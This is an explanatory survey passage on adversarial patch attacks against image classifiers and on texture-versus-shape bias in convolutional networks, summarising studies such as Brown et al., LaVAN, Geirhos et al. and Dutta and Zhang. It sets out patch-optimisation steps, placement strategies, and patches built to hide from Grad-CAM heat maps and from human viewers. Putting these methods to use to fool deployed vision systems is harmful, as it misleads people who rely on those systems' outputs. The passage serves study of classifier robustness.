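1. Pick a photograph, a location, a scale and a rotation at random.
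2. Transform the patch and paste it in.
3. Run the classifier and take the logarithm of the target's probability.
4. Compute the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels, and move them a small step in the direction that raises the result.
5. Repeat with new random choices.

Very few of the draws reinforce a detail that works in only one position, and the others cancel its effect. Because training uses the logarithm of the target's probability, raising that probability from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, so training concentrates on the cases where the patch fails.

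Brown and colleagues took the averaging from earlier work by Athalye and colleagues, who called it expectation over transformation. *Local Gradients Smoothing* explains that they needed it because noise computed for one fixed view loses its effect when the camera angle or lighting changes.

Brown and colleagues tested their patches on five ImageNet networks, including ResNet-50 and VGG16. They trained one patch against all five together, others against a single network, and others against four networks to attack the fifth as a black box. They tried each patch size on 400 photographs, at random positions. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) summarises the white-box results, reporting that the patch had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of the tests. A patch disguised as a tie-dye peace sign had to cover about 35%. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in at the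 same sizes, did much worse than the patches aimed at "toaster", so the optimised pattern has an effect beyond depicting a toaster.

The best-known demonstration used a real table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch lying on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. VGG16 was one of the networks that the patch had trained against, though. On a phone app whose model Brown and colleagues had no access to, the patch worked only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. (Attacks on road signs and other real objects raise further problems of their own.)

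### Patches that stay off the object

A patch could succeed just by covering the object the network needs to see. To reduce this possibility, Karmon and colleagues put their patches near the corners of the image. They attacked a network called Inception v3 with patches of 42 × 42 pixels in 299 × 299 images, about 2% of the area. Their objective differed slightly from that of Brown and colleagues. Each step raised the target class's score and lowered the score of the current top class, using raw scores rather than probabilities.

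They first made a separate patch for each combination of photograph, corner and target class. The network gave the target label with at least 90% confidence in 79% of cases, ranked the target first in 91%, and gave some wrong label in 98%. But shifting a patch by a single pixel brought back the original label with high confidence.

Karmon and colleagues then trained patches over 100 photographs and random locations, much as Brown and colleagues had done, for 14 target classes. One version allowed values outside the range that an image file can hold, which they compare to shining a very bright light into someone's eye. The other kept to ordinary pixel values. On 100 new photographs, with the patch in the bottom right corner, the results were:

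| Result | Values outside the normal range | Ordinary pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Target label with at least 90% confidence | 43% | 28.3% |
| Target label on top | 89% | 74.1% |
| Original label lost | 100% | 78.9% |

Only the right-hand column describes an attack that somebody could save as a picture, so it is the one to remember.

Success rates varied widely between target classes. On photographs of bananas, the "baseball" patch succeeded in 98% of trials, "tiger cat" in 71% and "volcano" in 6%. Karmon and colleagues tentatively suggest that a class with a distinctive local structure fits into a small square more easily than a class with a large overall shape. Many of the patches looked a bit like miniatures of their targets, with fur or eyes. Success also depended on the original class. Almost no patch worked well on photographs of academic gowns, and even the baseball patch caused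 only 18% of them to be labeled "baseball".

### How four cells can outweigh forty-five

For a 224 × 224 photograph, ResNet-50's last feature grid has 7 × 7 cells, so each class score is the mean of 49 local scores, one per cell.

Suppose the photograph shows an elephant, and "elephant" leads "tabby cat" by 2 in every cell. The total lead is 98 and the average lead is 2. An attacker now adds a patch that controls 4 cells. The other 45 still favour the elephant by 90 in total, so the cat wins if each of the 4 cells favours it by more than

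90 / 4 = 22.5

That is more than eleven times the elephant's lead in any cell. An ordinary network allows this because the features in the last grid have no upper limit, and training never penalises a cell for giving one class too large a lead. The network only has to label photographs correctly, and photographs rarely contain a pattern that produces a lead that extreme. An optimiser can search for such a pattern by following the gradient.

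For the cat to beat the elephant with 99% confidence, its average lead has to be larger, about 4.6, so its score has to exceed the elephant's by about 79 in each of the four cells.

The number of cells that the patch controls makes a big difference:

| Cells the patch controls | Lead the cat needs in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96 |
| 4 | 22.5 |
| 9 | 8.9 |
| 16 | 4.1 |

A patch of 64 × 64 pixels has the area of 4 cells, but it also affects neighbouring cells whose receptive fields overlap it, so the attacker's task is easier than the second row suggests. One remedy is to cap every local lead. With a cap of 10, four cells could contribute at most 40 against the elephant's 90. Some defences with proven guarantees limit local scores for this reason.

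In a vision transformer the patch has a second route, through the weights with which self-attention mixes the 196 tiles. A softmax over match scores sets these weights. If all the match scores are equal, each tile gets about 0.5% of the weight. If a tile inside the patch has a match score 8 higher than the rest, its weight rises to

e⁸ / (e⁸ + 195) ≈ 94%

If that happens for every tile, all their descriptions will come mostly from the patch. In the convolutional example, the 45 clean cells still counted as evidence for the elephant, but here the patch can change the evidence in the clean tiles before the final classification.

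In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) cite a finding by Fu and colleagues that transformers can be more susceptible than convolutional networks to local changes. Their own results don't settle whether transformers are easier to attack. With well-placed 64 × 64 patches, they report success rates of 99.98% on ResNet-50 and 99.99% on a standard vision transformer, which are both too close to 100% to reveal a difference.

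### Whether the patch has to stand out to the network

Brown and colleagues suggested that a patch works because it is far more salient to the network than any real object. They reasoned that a photograph may contain several things, but only one label counts as correct in ImageNet, so a network has to learn to pick out the most salient item.

Karmon and colleagues tried to repair attacked images to see whether the network would identify the patch as the source of its error. They took a picture of a killer whale that a patch had caused the network to label "baseball", used the gradient to adjust the whole image until the network labeled it a whale again, and mapped the changes. Many were inside the patch, but many others were on the whale's body. With an "iPod" patch and a "tree frog" patch, the changes were mostly outside the patch. Karmon and colleagues concluded that the network doesn't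 usually identify the patch as the main cause of the error.

I would not put too much weight on this alone, because such a map shows where small changes would help most, which may not be where the error came from. If a patch has pushed some cells to an extreme, strengthening the whale may be an easier fix than reversing the patch's effect.

Stronger evidence comes from Grad-CAM, a method for drawing a heat map of the regions that support a label. It weights each channel of the last feature grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds up the weighted channels, and keeps the positive part. For ResNet-50, the result is a map of the local scores in the example above, without the negative ones. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) trained patches to change the label while staying out of the heat map. On a network based on VGG19,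 these patches changed the label 94.7% of the time, against 94.3% for ordinary patches, while the patch's share of the heat map fell from 37.9% to 3.2%. The hidden patches also showed up much less in another kind of map, made by sliding a small black box over the image, although that network had extra training to improve its heat maps.

Dutta and Zhang (2025) designed the patches in *IAP* to be hidden from people, not from Grad-CAM. Still, averaged over four networks, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map lay outside the patch in 70% of the attacked images, ranging from 54% for ResNet-50 to 81% for the larger of two transformers. Early patches often dominated the heat map, but a patch doesn't have to. In the grid example, it only has to tip the total, and it can do that without producing the highest peak if its influence spreads through overlapping receptive fields.

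### Where a patch does most damage

In the grid example, the elephant's lead was the same in every cell. Suppose instead that the elephant fills 9 cells with a lead of 10 in each, and the other 40 cells are neutral. A patch on 4 background cells has to overcome the full lead of 90, or 22.5 per cell, as before. A patch on 4 of the elephant's cells removes 40 of that lead, so it has to overcome only the remaining 50, or 12.5 per cell.

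Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, ran a large-scale test of how a patch's position affects a classifier's output. For their dataset, PatchMap, they took ten patches from *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), each optimised against several networks at once. They pasted the patches into ImageNet photographs at every second pixel, in three sizes, and recorded ResNet-50's label and confidence each time. They call the benchmark exhaustive, but they count about 19 billion possible placements, and the first release is based on about 110 million runs of the network.

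The table gives the share of correctly classified photographs for which at least one position produced a wrong label.

| Patch size | Share of image | "Plate" patch | "Guitar" patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 5.0% | 84% | 94% |
| 25 × 25 | 1.2% | 79% | 82% |
| 10 × 10 | 0.2% | 69% | 71% |

The last row counts any wrong label as a success, and the attacker gets thousands of tries per photograph. Some photographs are so close to a boundary between two labels that covering the right spot with almost anything would change the label. It's hard to know how much of the 69% is due to the pattern without running the same search with a plain grey square.

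Kimhi and colleagues tested a way to place the patch without trying every position. They ran a separate segmentation network, which marks the pixels that belong to an object, and put the patch where it covered as much of the object as possible. With the 50 × 50 plate patch, this fooled ResNet-50 on 46% of photographs, compared with 39% for random positions and 32% for the best of four fixed positions near the centre. Across four ordinary networks, the average gain over random positions was 6.5 percentage points according to the paper's table, though its text gives 8. The method takes little computation, but it helps only slightly and falls far short of the 84% that the best position achieves.

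In the same experiment, adversarial training against faint noise gave little protection against patches. A ResNet-50 trained this way still failed on 36% of photographs with the plate patch in random positions, compared with 39% for the ordinary network. The gap was somewhat wider for the guitar patch, at 24% compared with 32%.

The earlier *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) found even less benefit from careful placement. Patches did slightly better in regions that mattered more to the network, but the difference was not statistically significant. Using the same placement rule in training and testing mattered more. The two results are compatible, since a smaller experiment can easily miss a gain of about six points.

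Kazoom and colleagues reported a much larger effect of position than PatchMap did. Their 32 × 32 patch fooled ResNet-50 97.8% of the time when placed at the peak of a Grad-CAM map, against 5.0% at a random position and 4.8% at the centre. But they had trained their patches at the Grad-CAM peak and not at the other two positions. Their figures are also inconsistent. For one transformer and one patch size, random placement produces the chosen label 57.9% of the time in one table and 97.9% in another. The true effect of position is probably much closer to PatchMap's estimate.

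### A rickshaw labelled "Indian elephant"

The patches of Brown and colleagues are garish, and Kazoom and colleagues wanted some that look like ordinary pictures. They start from a seed image s, such as a photograph of a dog, and train a second network G, the generator, to alter it. The generator's loss has three parts:

loss = −log P(target | x with G(s) pasted in) + ‖G(s) − s‖² + ‖φ(G(s)) − φ(s)‖²

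The first part falls as the victim network becomes more confident in the target label. The second keeps the patch's pixels close to the seed's. The third keeps the patch's features φ, which a fixed VGG16 network computes, close to the seed's, so that the patch keeps the general look of a dog. A patch counted as realistic if at least eight of ten people judged that it blended naturally into the scene.

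Kazoom and colleagues show a dog-like patch that makes a network label a rickshaw "Indian elephant", though a person looking at the picture sees neither the outline of an elephant nor its skin. The paper also shows a sports car mislabeled as a "theater" and a minivan mislabeled as a "monarch butterfly".

For ResNet-50 they report how success depends on the size of the patch:

| Patch size | Share of image | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
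|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 0.1% | 19.3% | 5.5% |
| 16 × 16 | 0.5% | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| 32 × 32 | 2.0% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| 64 × 64 | 8.2% | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| 128 × 128 | 32.7% | 100% | 100% |

Kazoom and colleagues' results are better read as white-box, although they call the attack black-box because a stand-in ResNet-50 chooses the patch's position. Every training step follows the gradient of a loss whose first part is the victim model's output, and computing that gradient exactly requires the victim's parameters.

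Comparisons with older methods also need care, because papers report very different success rates for the same method. Kazoom and colleagues report 20.9% for Brown and colleagues' method with a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, while Dutta and Zhang report 99.1% on ResNet-50 with a patch of 84 × 84 pixels. The larger patch accounts for some of the difference, but Brown and colleagues themselves measured about 90% with a patch covering roughly 10% of the image, so the set-ups must differ in other ways too.

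### Several patches of any shape

Most of this work fixes the patch as one square and optimises its contents. Letting the attacker choose the number, shape and position of patches makes the search enormous. A single 50 × 50 square fits into a 224 × 224 photograph in 30,625 positions. Three such squares, with overlaps allowed, can be placed in nearly 5 trillion ways, not counting the choice of colours. The gradient is of limited help because the mask marks each pixel as either patch or not, with a one or a zero, so the attacker can't adjust it in small steps.

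*Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information* (2024) works backwards from noise over the whole image, trimming it point by point until the remainder forms patches. The attacker has to fix their number and shape beforehand. Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, search over all the choices together and use no gradients. They first compress the description of the patches into fewer numbers, then search in two phases:

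1. Differential evolution finds a mask and a rough content for it. The algorithm keeps a population of candidates, makes new ones by adding the difference between two candidates to a third, and keeps whichever works better.
2. A second evolutionary method leaves the mask alone and refines the content.

A further step merges neighbouring pieces into connected, irregular patches, which an attacker could cut out and stick on. Yang and colleagues report that this significantly outperforms several leading attacks and attribute the improvement to the joint search.

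Differential evolution doesn't need the model's parameters because it only compares candidates. *Query-Efficient Decision-based* (2023) used it to make patches against models that return only a label.

The mask formula covers all of this unchanged, because the entries of m that equal 1 can form one region of any shape or several separate regions. Defences are less flexible, and one that assumes a single square patch of a known size gives no guarantee against three irregular patches, even if their total area is smaller.

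### When nobody can see the patch

Dutta and Zhang's patches are large, at 84 × 84 pixels or 14% of the picture, but people rarely find them. The method exploits people's tendency to notice changes on smooth surfaces and along edges more than in busy texture. For every possible patch position, it multiplies each pixel's Grad-CAM value by a measure of how much the neighbouring pixels vary, adds up the products, and picks the position with the highest total. This favours areas that influence the network's prediction and have enough texture to hide a change.

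The patch starts as a copy of the pixels it replaces. Each step raises the probability of the target class and lowers that of the correct class, with a penalty for changes to smooth areas of the surface. The gradient is averaged over red, green and blue, so a pixel gets lighter or darker but keeps its base colour. The process stops when the target class reaches 90% confidence or after 1,000 steps.

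The attack was tested on 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, with "toaster" as the target. It succeeded on 99.5% of them against ResNet-50, 99.1% against VGG16, and 99.6% and 99.4% against two transformers. Against the larger transformer, a patch covering 2% of the image still succeeded 72.2% of the time. Larger patches were also harder to see, because the attack could spread the change more thinly.

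Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people pairs of clean and attacked photographs and asked which was which. The participants all had a background in machine learning, and most knew about adversarial examples. They picked out the attacked picture in 4.2% of cases. For a comparison attack, which used projected gradient descent with an L∞ limit of 16/255 on the change to each pixel, they did so in 94.5%.

An invisible patch still counts as a patch under the definition used here, which requires only that the change be confined to a small region where pixels can take any value. Dutta and Zhang's penalty discourages some values but rules none out. They argue that this freedom is essential for reaching a chosen label. Their own comparison supports this only in part, since the attack with the 16/255 limit also reached the target on 96.5% to 98.8% of photographs for three of the networks. It fell well behind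 only on the larger transformer, at 70.5%.

Some attacks limit both the area they change and how much they change each pixel. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) uses the formula x + N · M, which adds noise N to the image x inside a mask M and keeps the original pixels underneath. If the noise also has to stay small, the attack is better described as a perturbation confined to a region than as a patch. A patch attacker could choose the same pixel values, so a proof that covers every possible patch of a given size and shape also covers these faint changes, but a detector that looks for a conspicuous square can miss them.

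The invisible patch is less convenient than the toaster sticker. It has to match the exact pixels around it, so the attacker has to compute a new one for each photograph and edit the image file. Computing each patch takes about 19 seconds on a data-centre processor for the larger transformer. When Dutta and Zhang made patches for printing, they started from a picture of a sticker instead.

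## Texture against shape: the cat with elephant skin

An adversarial patch replaces only one small region of an object, whereas a cue-conflict image keeps the shape of one object and covers it with the texture of another. Geirhos and colleagues built the best-known set of cue-conflict images to settle a disagreement about how convolutional networks recognize objects. Many researchers believed that the networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, but scattered results suggested that textures mattered more.

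Texture here means a region with the same statistics throughout, such as fur or skin. A picture crowded with bottles also counts as a texture, though a single bottle does not. Shape means all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

### How style transfer puts elephant skin on a cat

The images come from a style-transfer method that Gatys and colleagues introduced. It needs a network that somebody has already trained, but uses it only to measure pictures. Let F(i, k) be the output of filter i at position k. These outputs record which patterns a picture contains and where they are. To describe texture, the method throws away the "where" by adding up over all positions:

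G(i, j) = Σₖ F(i, k) · F(j, k)

Suppose one filter responds to wrinkles and another to grey areas, and their outputs at three positions are 2, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 3. Then G for this pair is (2 × 1) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 3) = 5. If the three positions trade places, the total is still 5. G measures how strongly wrinkles and grey occur together, but not where in the picture.

The algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new picture x, step by step, to reduce

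α · ‖F(x) − F(cat)‖² + β · ‖G(x) − G(skin)‖²

where α and β set the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the cat's contours in place. The second, which in practice covers several layers of the network, fills the picture with the patterns of elephant skin.

This method changes pixels by following a gradient, as some attacks do, but its formula contains no class label, so it does not optimise the images to fool the classifier under test. Geirhos and colleagues also paired the source pictures at random instead of searching for combinations that a network would get wrong.

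### 1,280 pictures, ten people and four networks

The experiment used 16 everyday categories: elephant, cat, dog, bear, bird, car, truck, bicycle, boat, airplane, chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks recognised, so that a network could not fail on a combined image because it didn't recognise one of the source pictures.

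They made 1,280 combined images, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of them the two categories are the same, which leaves 1,200 in which shape and texture conflict.

Every image in the set has a shape label and a texture label, according to *geirhos_conflict_stimuli*, TensorFlow's documentation for a downloadable copy. The five images of elephant shapes with cat texture are therefore labeled "elephant" for shape and "cat" for texture. These labels record how the images were made, not how a network classified them, but anyone could find that out by running the public networks on the public images.

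Ten people saw all 1,280 images with neutral instructions. Each trial lasted 2.2 seconds:

1. A square appeared for 300 milliseconds to fix the person's gaze.
2. The image appeared for 200 milliseconds. (The paper's main text gives 300, but only the appendix's 200 fits the total.)
3. A noise pattern covered the screen for 200 milliseconds. It was meant to limit feedback within the brain's visual system, since the networks have no such feedback.
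4. The person had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons.

The whole study had nine experiments, 97 observers and 48,560 trials, of which 38,400 used the combined images. Geirhos and colleagues tested the networks on the same images and mapped the networks' 1,000 labels to the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

For the well-known example, they published ResNet-50's top three labels for both source pictures and for the combination:

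| Picture | First label | Second label | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant skin alone | Indian elephant, 81.4% | indri, 10.3% | black swan, 8.2% |
| Ordinary cat | tabby cat, 71.1% | grey fox, 17.3% | Siamese cat, 3.3% |
| Cat shape, elephant skin | Indian elephant, 63.9% | indri, 26.4% | black swan, 9.6% |

The classifier gives the combined picture the same top three labels as the skin alone, in the same order. The other 997 classes, including every kind of cat, together get about 0.1% of the probability. Adding the cat's shape shifted some probability from elephant to indri (a large lemur), but almost none to cat.

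### What shape bias counts

Geirhos and colleagues summarised the answers in one number:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network classifies the 1,200 images and its answer matches the shape 200 times, the texture 700 times and neither 300 times. Its shape bias is 200/900, or 22%. A second network that matches the shape only 20 times, the texture 70 times and neither 1,110 times also gets 22%, although it recognised the shape or texture in only 90 images. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) criticises the measure for this reason. The problem matters in practice because many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks, according to Geirhos and colleagues.

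| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks classified images by texture more often than by shape, though AlexNet did so only narrowly. VGG-16's result may partly reflect the method, since Gatys and colleagues measured texture with VGG-19, a closely related network. That can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50 has a different design and classified by shape nearly as rarely. A much deeper network, a very compact one and one trained on a different collection of photographs also classified by texture more often than by shape.

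How people understood the task does not explain their preference for shape. When Geirhos and colleagues asked another ten people to ignore texture, the results hardly changed. Ten more were told to ignore shape and click on the texture, and they still showed a substantial shape bias.

The researchers had first tried simpler pictures. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on line drawings, but this could be because they had never seen such pictures in training. Images that combine one object's shape with another's texture look more like photographs and force the networks to choose between the two cues. One objection, raised in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), is that the winning cue may simply be the more salient one.

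### Classifying from small regions

One possible reason training produces a preference for texture is that texture is enough for the task. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested this with BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 with a capped receptive field. They replaced many of the network's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which take no input from neighbouring positions. As a result, each unit in the last layer covers at most 9 × 9, 17 × 17 or 33 × 33 pixels of the image, depending on the version.

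A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each small region and turns them into scores for all 1,000 classes. It then averages the scores over the regions and applies softmax, so the arrangement of the regions doesn't affect the result. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would give the model more evidence for "bike" than a picture of a bicycle, since the model ignores whether there is a frame.

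With regions of 17 × 17 pixels, the model's top five labels included the correct one for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about as often as AlexNet's. The most influential regions show that it often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people in the training photographs pose holding the fish. It recognised book jackets by their lettering and confused them with T-shirts.

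Brendel and Bethge tested whether an ordinary network works in a similar way by scrambling photographs. Their method, based on the same G values as style transfer, keeps local patterns but destroys the overall arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise.

The comparison is weaker for newer designs. When Brendel and Bethge masked several parts of a picture, the effects on VGG-16's score mostly added up if the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart, as they do in a BagNet. In deeper and more accurate networks, the parts interacted more. The scrambling method also doesn't work on ResNets, so ResNet-50 has no figure comparable to the 79.4%.

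### Training on pictures with unreliable textures

If networks rely on texture because it helps them classify images, they should stop when it no longer helps. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting, chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept the original label. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, an elephant can have any painting's brushwork, so texture is almost useless for predicting the label. They used a faster style-transfer method than for the test images, which also meant that a network could not do well on the test just by learning one method's quirks.

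The repainting removed most of the local clues. A BagNet limited to 9 × 9 pixel regions has a top-five accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the stylised pictures. ResNet-50 fell from 92.9% to 79.0%, so the stylised pictures still contained clues it could use. Training on them raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. Since the network's design was the same, the preference for texture must come largely from the training pictures.

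Geirhos and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on both sets together. The table shows each network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and its average error under 15 kinds of image damage, including noise, blur and weather effects. The error is scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better.

| Training pictures | Shape bias | Accuracy, first label | Error on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
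| ImageNet | 22% | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81% | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | not given | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | not given | 76.7% | 73.8 |

Training only on stylised pictures lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points. It helped against some kinds of image damage and hurt against others. The error fell from 79.8 to 71.2 under Gaussian noise but rose from 74.7 to 88.8 under out-of-focus blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network learned to rely on sharp edges, which blur removes.

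Training on both sets reduced the error for 13 of the 15 kinds of damage. More training on ordinary photographs then raised accuracy slightly above the original network's, but undid more than half of the improvement on damaged pictures. This final network was also the best starting point for an object detector, raising its score on a standard test from 70.7 to 75.1.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that more shape bias improves accuracy and robustness, but their results support only the narrower claim that adding stylised pictures to ordinary ones in training helps. The one network with a known high shape bias was less accurate and, averaged over all 15 kinds of damage, no more robust. The networks that improved may also have had a higher shape bias, but the paper doesn't report it.

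Training that imitates the development of human eyesight can also raise shape bias, as Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. Their training pictures start out blurred, pale and low in contrast, and improve in line with measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, ordinary training gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 34%. The strongest version of the new training gave 90%, the same as for four-year-old children. A milder version gave 70% and raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. The gradual increase in contrast mattered most. Networks trained with it reached a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for gradual sharpening alone.

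Lu and colleagues also tested networks on scenes whose parts together form a large hidden shape. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred pictures identified the shape 14.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 36.2% for their own best network. A high shape bias on cue-conflict images therefore does not mean that a network recognizes overall shape well.

Ordinary training still produces a preference for texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found this preference in standard networks on a new cue-conflict set made from small images, though language guidance during training shifted the networks towards shape. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), generative models, which learn what images look like and not only how to label them, favoured shape much more than traditional convolutional networks did. The results differed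 a lot between object categories.

### Silhouettes, glass animals and jagged edges

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, changed textures without style transfer. They filled each of 40 silhouettes with a surface cut from a photograph of another object and gave the pictures to VGG-19. Its first label matched the shape for five pictures, the texture for four, and neither for the other 31. For example, it labeled an airplane filled with otter fur a "hatchet". The formula for shape bias would give 5/9, or 56%, which is misleading because it leaves out the 31 pictures that matched neither.

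Baker and colleagues instead compared the probabilities of the two labels in every picture. The texture label had the higher probability in 23 pictures and the shape label in 17. The shape label had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only three of the 20 animals. One reason they suggest is that texture is a more reliable clue than outline for animals but not for many man-made objects, which is close to Khurshudov's explanation for the leopard-print sofa.

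They also tried photographs of 20 glass figurines, half of them animals. Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet ranked the correct label first for any of them. VGG-19's first choice for a glass elephant was "Egyptian cat", and it gave that label a higher probability for the elephant than for a glass tiger. This comes closer to an elephant labelled as a cat than the elephant labelled as a clock does, but it was an ornament, and nobody had altered the photograph to fool a network.

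VGG-19 did better with plain black silhouettes. It had the correct label among its top five for 20 of 40, so it must have used something about their outlines. To find out what, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that the network recognised and altered them in two ways. In one version they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local curves. In the other they kept the overall shape but gave the outline a sawtooth edge. People saw each picture for one second.

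| Silhouette | VGG-19, correct label in top five | People, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% |

Six pictures is a small sample, but the difference is almost as large as it could be. It also suggests that "texture against shape" is too simple. VGG-19 used curved pieces of outline, which are part of an object's shape, but it seems not to have used their arrangement.

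### Animal skins on three-dimensional objects

Style-transferred images and filled silhouettes both look artificial. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) instead changed the textures of three-dimensional models and then used software to render them in realistic scenes, so the new surface followed the object's form and caught the light. They put seven animal skins, including elephant, on everyday objects such as a mug, a helmet and a teapot, and rendered the results from many angles.

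The classifier was ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. On pictures it had labelled correctly with the original surface, the new skins reduced accuracy by 90% to 95%, with little difference between skins. Its labels usually fitted the skin better than the object. The exception was a pitcher, which it most often labelled "vase". Leclerc and colleagues suggest that vases in the training photographs have such varied surfaces that the network had to learn their shape.

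These tests measure average results over poses and camera positions and don't search for the worst case. Leclerc and colleagues also recreated some of their rendered scenes with real objects, and in 85% of cases the network was either right on both versions or wrong on both. But that comparison varied the position and angle of objects with their normal surfaces, so it doesn't directly confirm the result for animal skins.

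Shading seems to help networks use shape. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) rendered 120,000 pictures with swapped textures. People were much better than every network at naming the shape, but the gap was smaller when the pictures included shading and shadows than when only the outline showed the shape.

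### Texture in ordinary photographs

All of these experiments alter an object's appearance or use an unusual object. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for the influence of texture in unaltered photographs. They recorded how ResNet-50 labelled 362,880 pictures of 56 kinds of texture, such as "striped" or "waffled". ResNet-50 gave more than 25,000 of the pictures an object label with nearly 100% confidence, although they showed no object. From the labels, they calculated how strongly the network associates each texture with each class. It associates grids with window screens, for example, and waffled surfaces with waffle irons.

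They then assigned a texture to each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from the training pictures. They did this by comparing the network's output for the photograph with its typical output for each texture. Several networks were far more accurate on photographs with the most common texture for their class than on the rest, by up to 66 percentage points. Hoak and colleagues applied the same method to ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. The assigned texture differed from the most common one for the correct class in over 90% of these photographs, and the researchers conclude that texture bias explains the errors.

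That conclusion is too strong, because the method is partly circular. It assigns a texture to each photograph using only the network's output, not the surface shown in the photograph. If the network labels a photograph of a lizard "honeycomb", the output will resemble the one it gives for honeycomb textures, so the method will tend to assign that texture whatever the photograph shows. Wrong labels would therefore coincide with mismatched textures even if texture had not caused the errors.

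A test with people gives the method some independent support. Ten graduate students each looked at 200 photographs and chose which of four textures fit best. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, so the 61% does not measure how well the method identifies textures in ImageNet-A.

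## Whether convolutional networks really rely on texture

In most cue-conflict images, an ordinary ResNet-50 follows the texture and people follow the shape. No one in the debate disputes this, or that different training can make the same network follow shape more often. The dispute is about a stronger claim, that convolutional networks rely on texture by nature. The argument for it has three premises:

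1. Cue-conflict images separate shape from texture and give each a fair chance.
2. If texture wins when it conflicts with shape, the network also relies on texture in ordinary photographs, where the two agree.
3. The cause lies in the design of convolutional networks and not in their training.

Geirhos and colleagues themselves found evidence against the last premise, since ResNet-50 favoured shape after they trained it on stylised pictures. Other researchers have since challenged all three premises.

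### Chair parts, backgrounds and answer icons

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that style transfer copies more than surface patterns. In one of their examples, a boat given the "texture" of a chair also shows pieces of the chair's contours. The method makes this likely because filters in later layers respond to fairly large patterns, so a "texture" can include whole object parts in the wrong places.

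People also find these textures hard to name. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues asked 88 participants to identify shapes and textures. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement on the cue-conflict images was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture.

Burgert and colleagues also suspect that the original experiment biased people towards shape, because participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes. The criticism is fair, but the icons probably explain little of the result. In Baker and colleagues' 2026 experiment, 125 participants answered with keys instead of icons. They identified the shape correctly in 87% of trials when asked for the shape, and the texture in 56% when asked for the texture. This measures ability rather than preference, but shape was clearly easier to identify even without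 icons.

The most serious objection is that style transfer paints the whole picture, so elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat. ResNet-50 averages its class scores over 49 cells. If the cat fills 15 of them, the other 34 contain evidence for an elephant and none for a cat.

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested this by running an ordinary ResNet-50 on edited versions of the original images. The table shows how often the network's answer matched the shape or the texture, as a share of all images.

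| Version of the images | Shape | Texture | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 14% | 52% | 21% |
| Landscape behind the object | 32% | 26% | 55% |
| White background | 44% | 22% | 66% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 50% | 7% | 88% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 38% | 5% | 89% |

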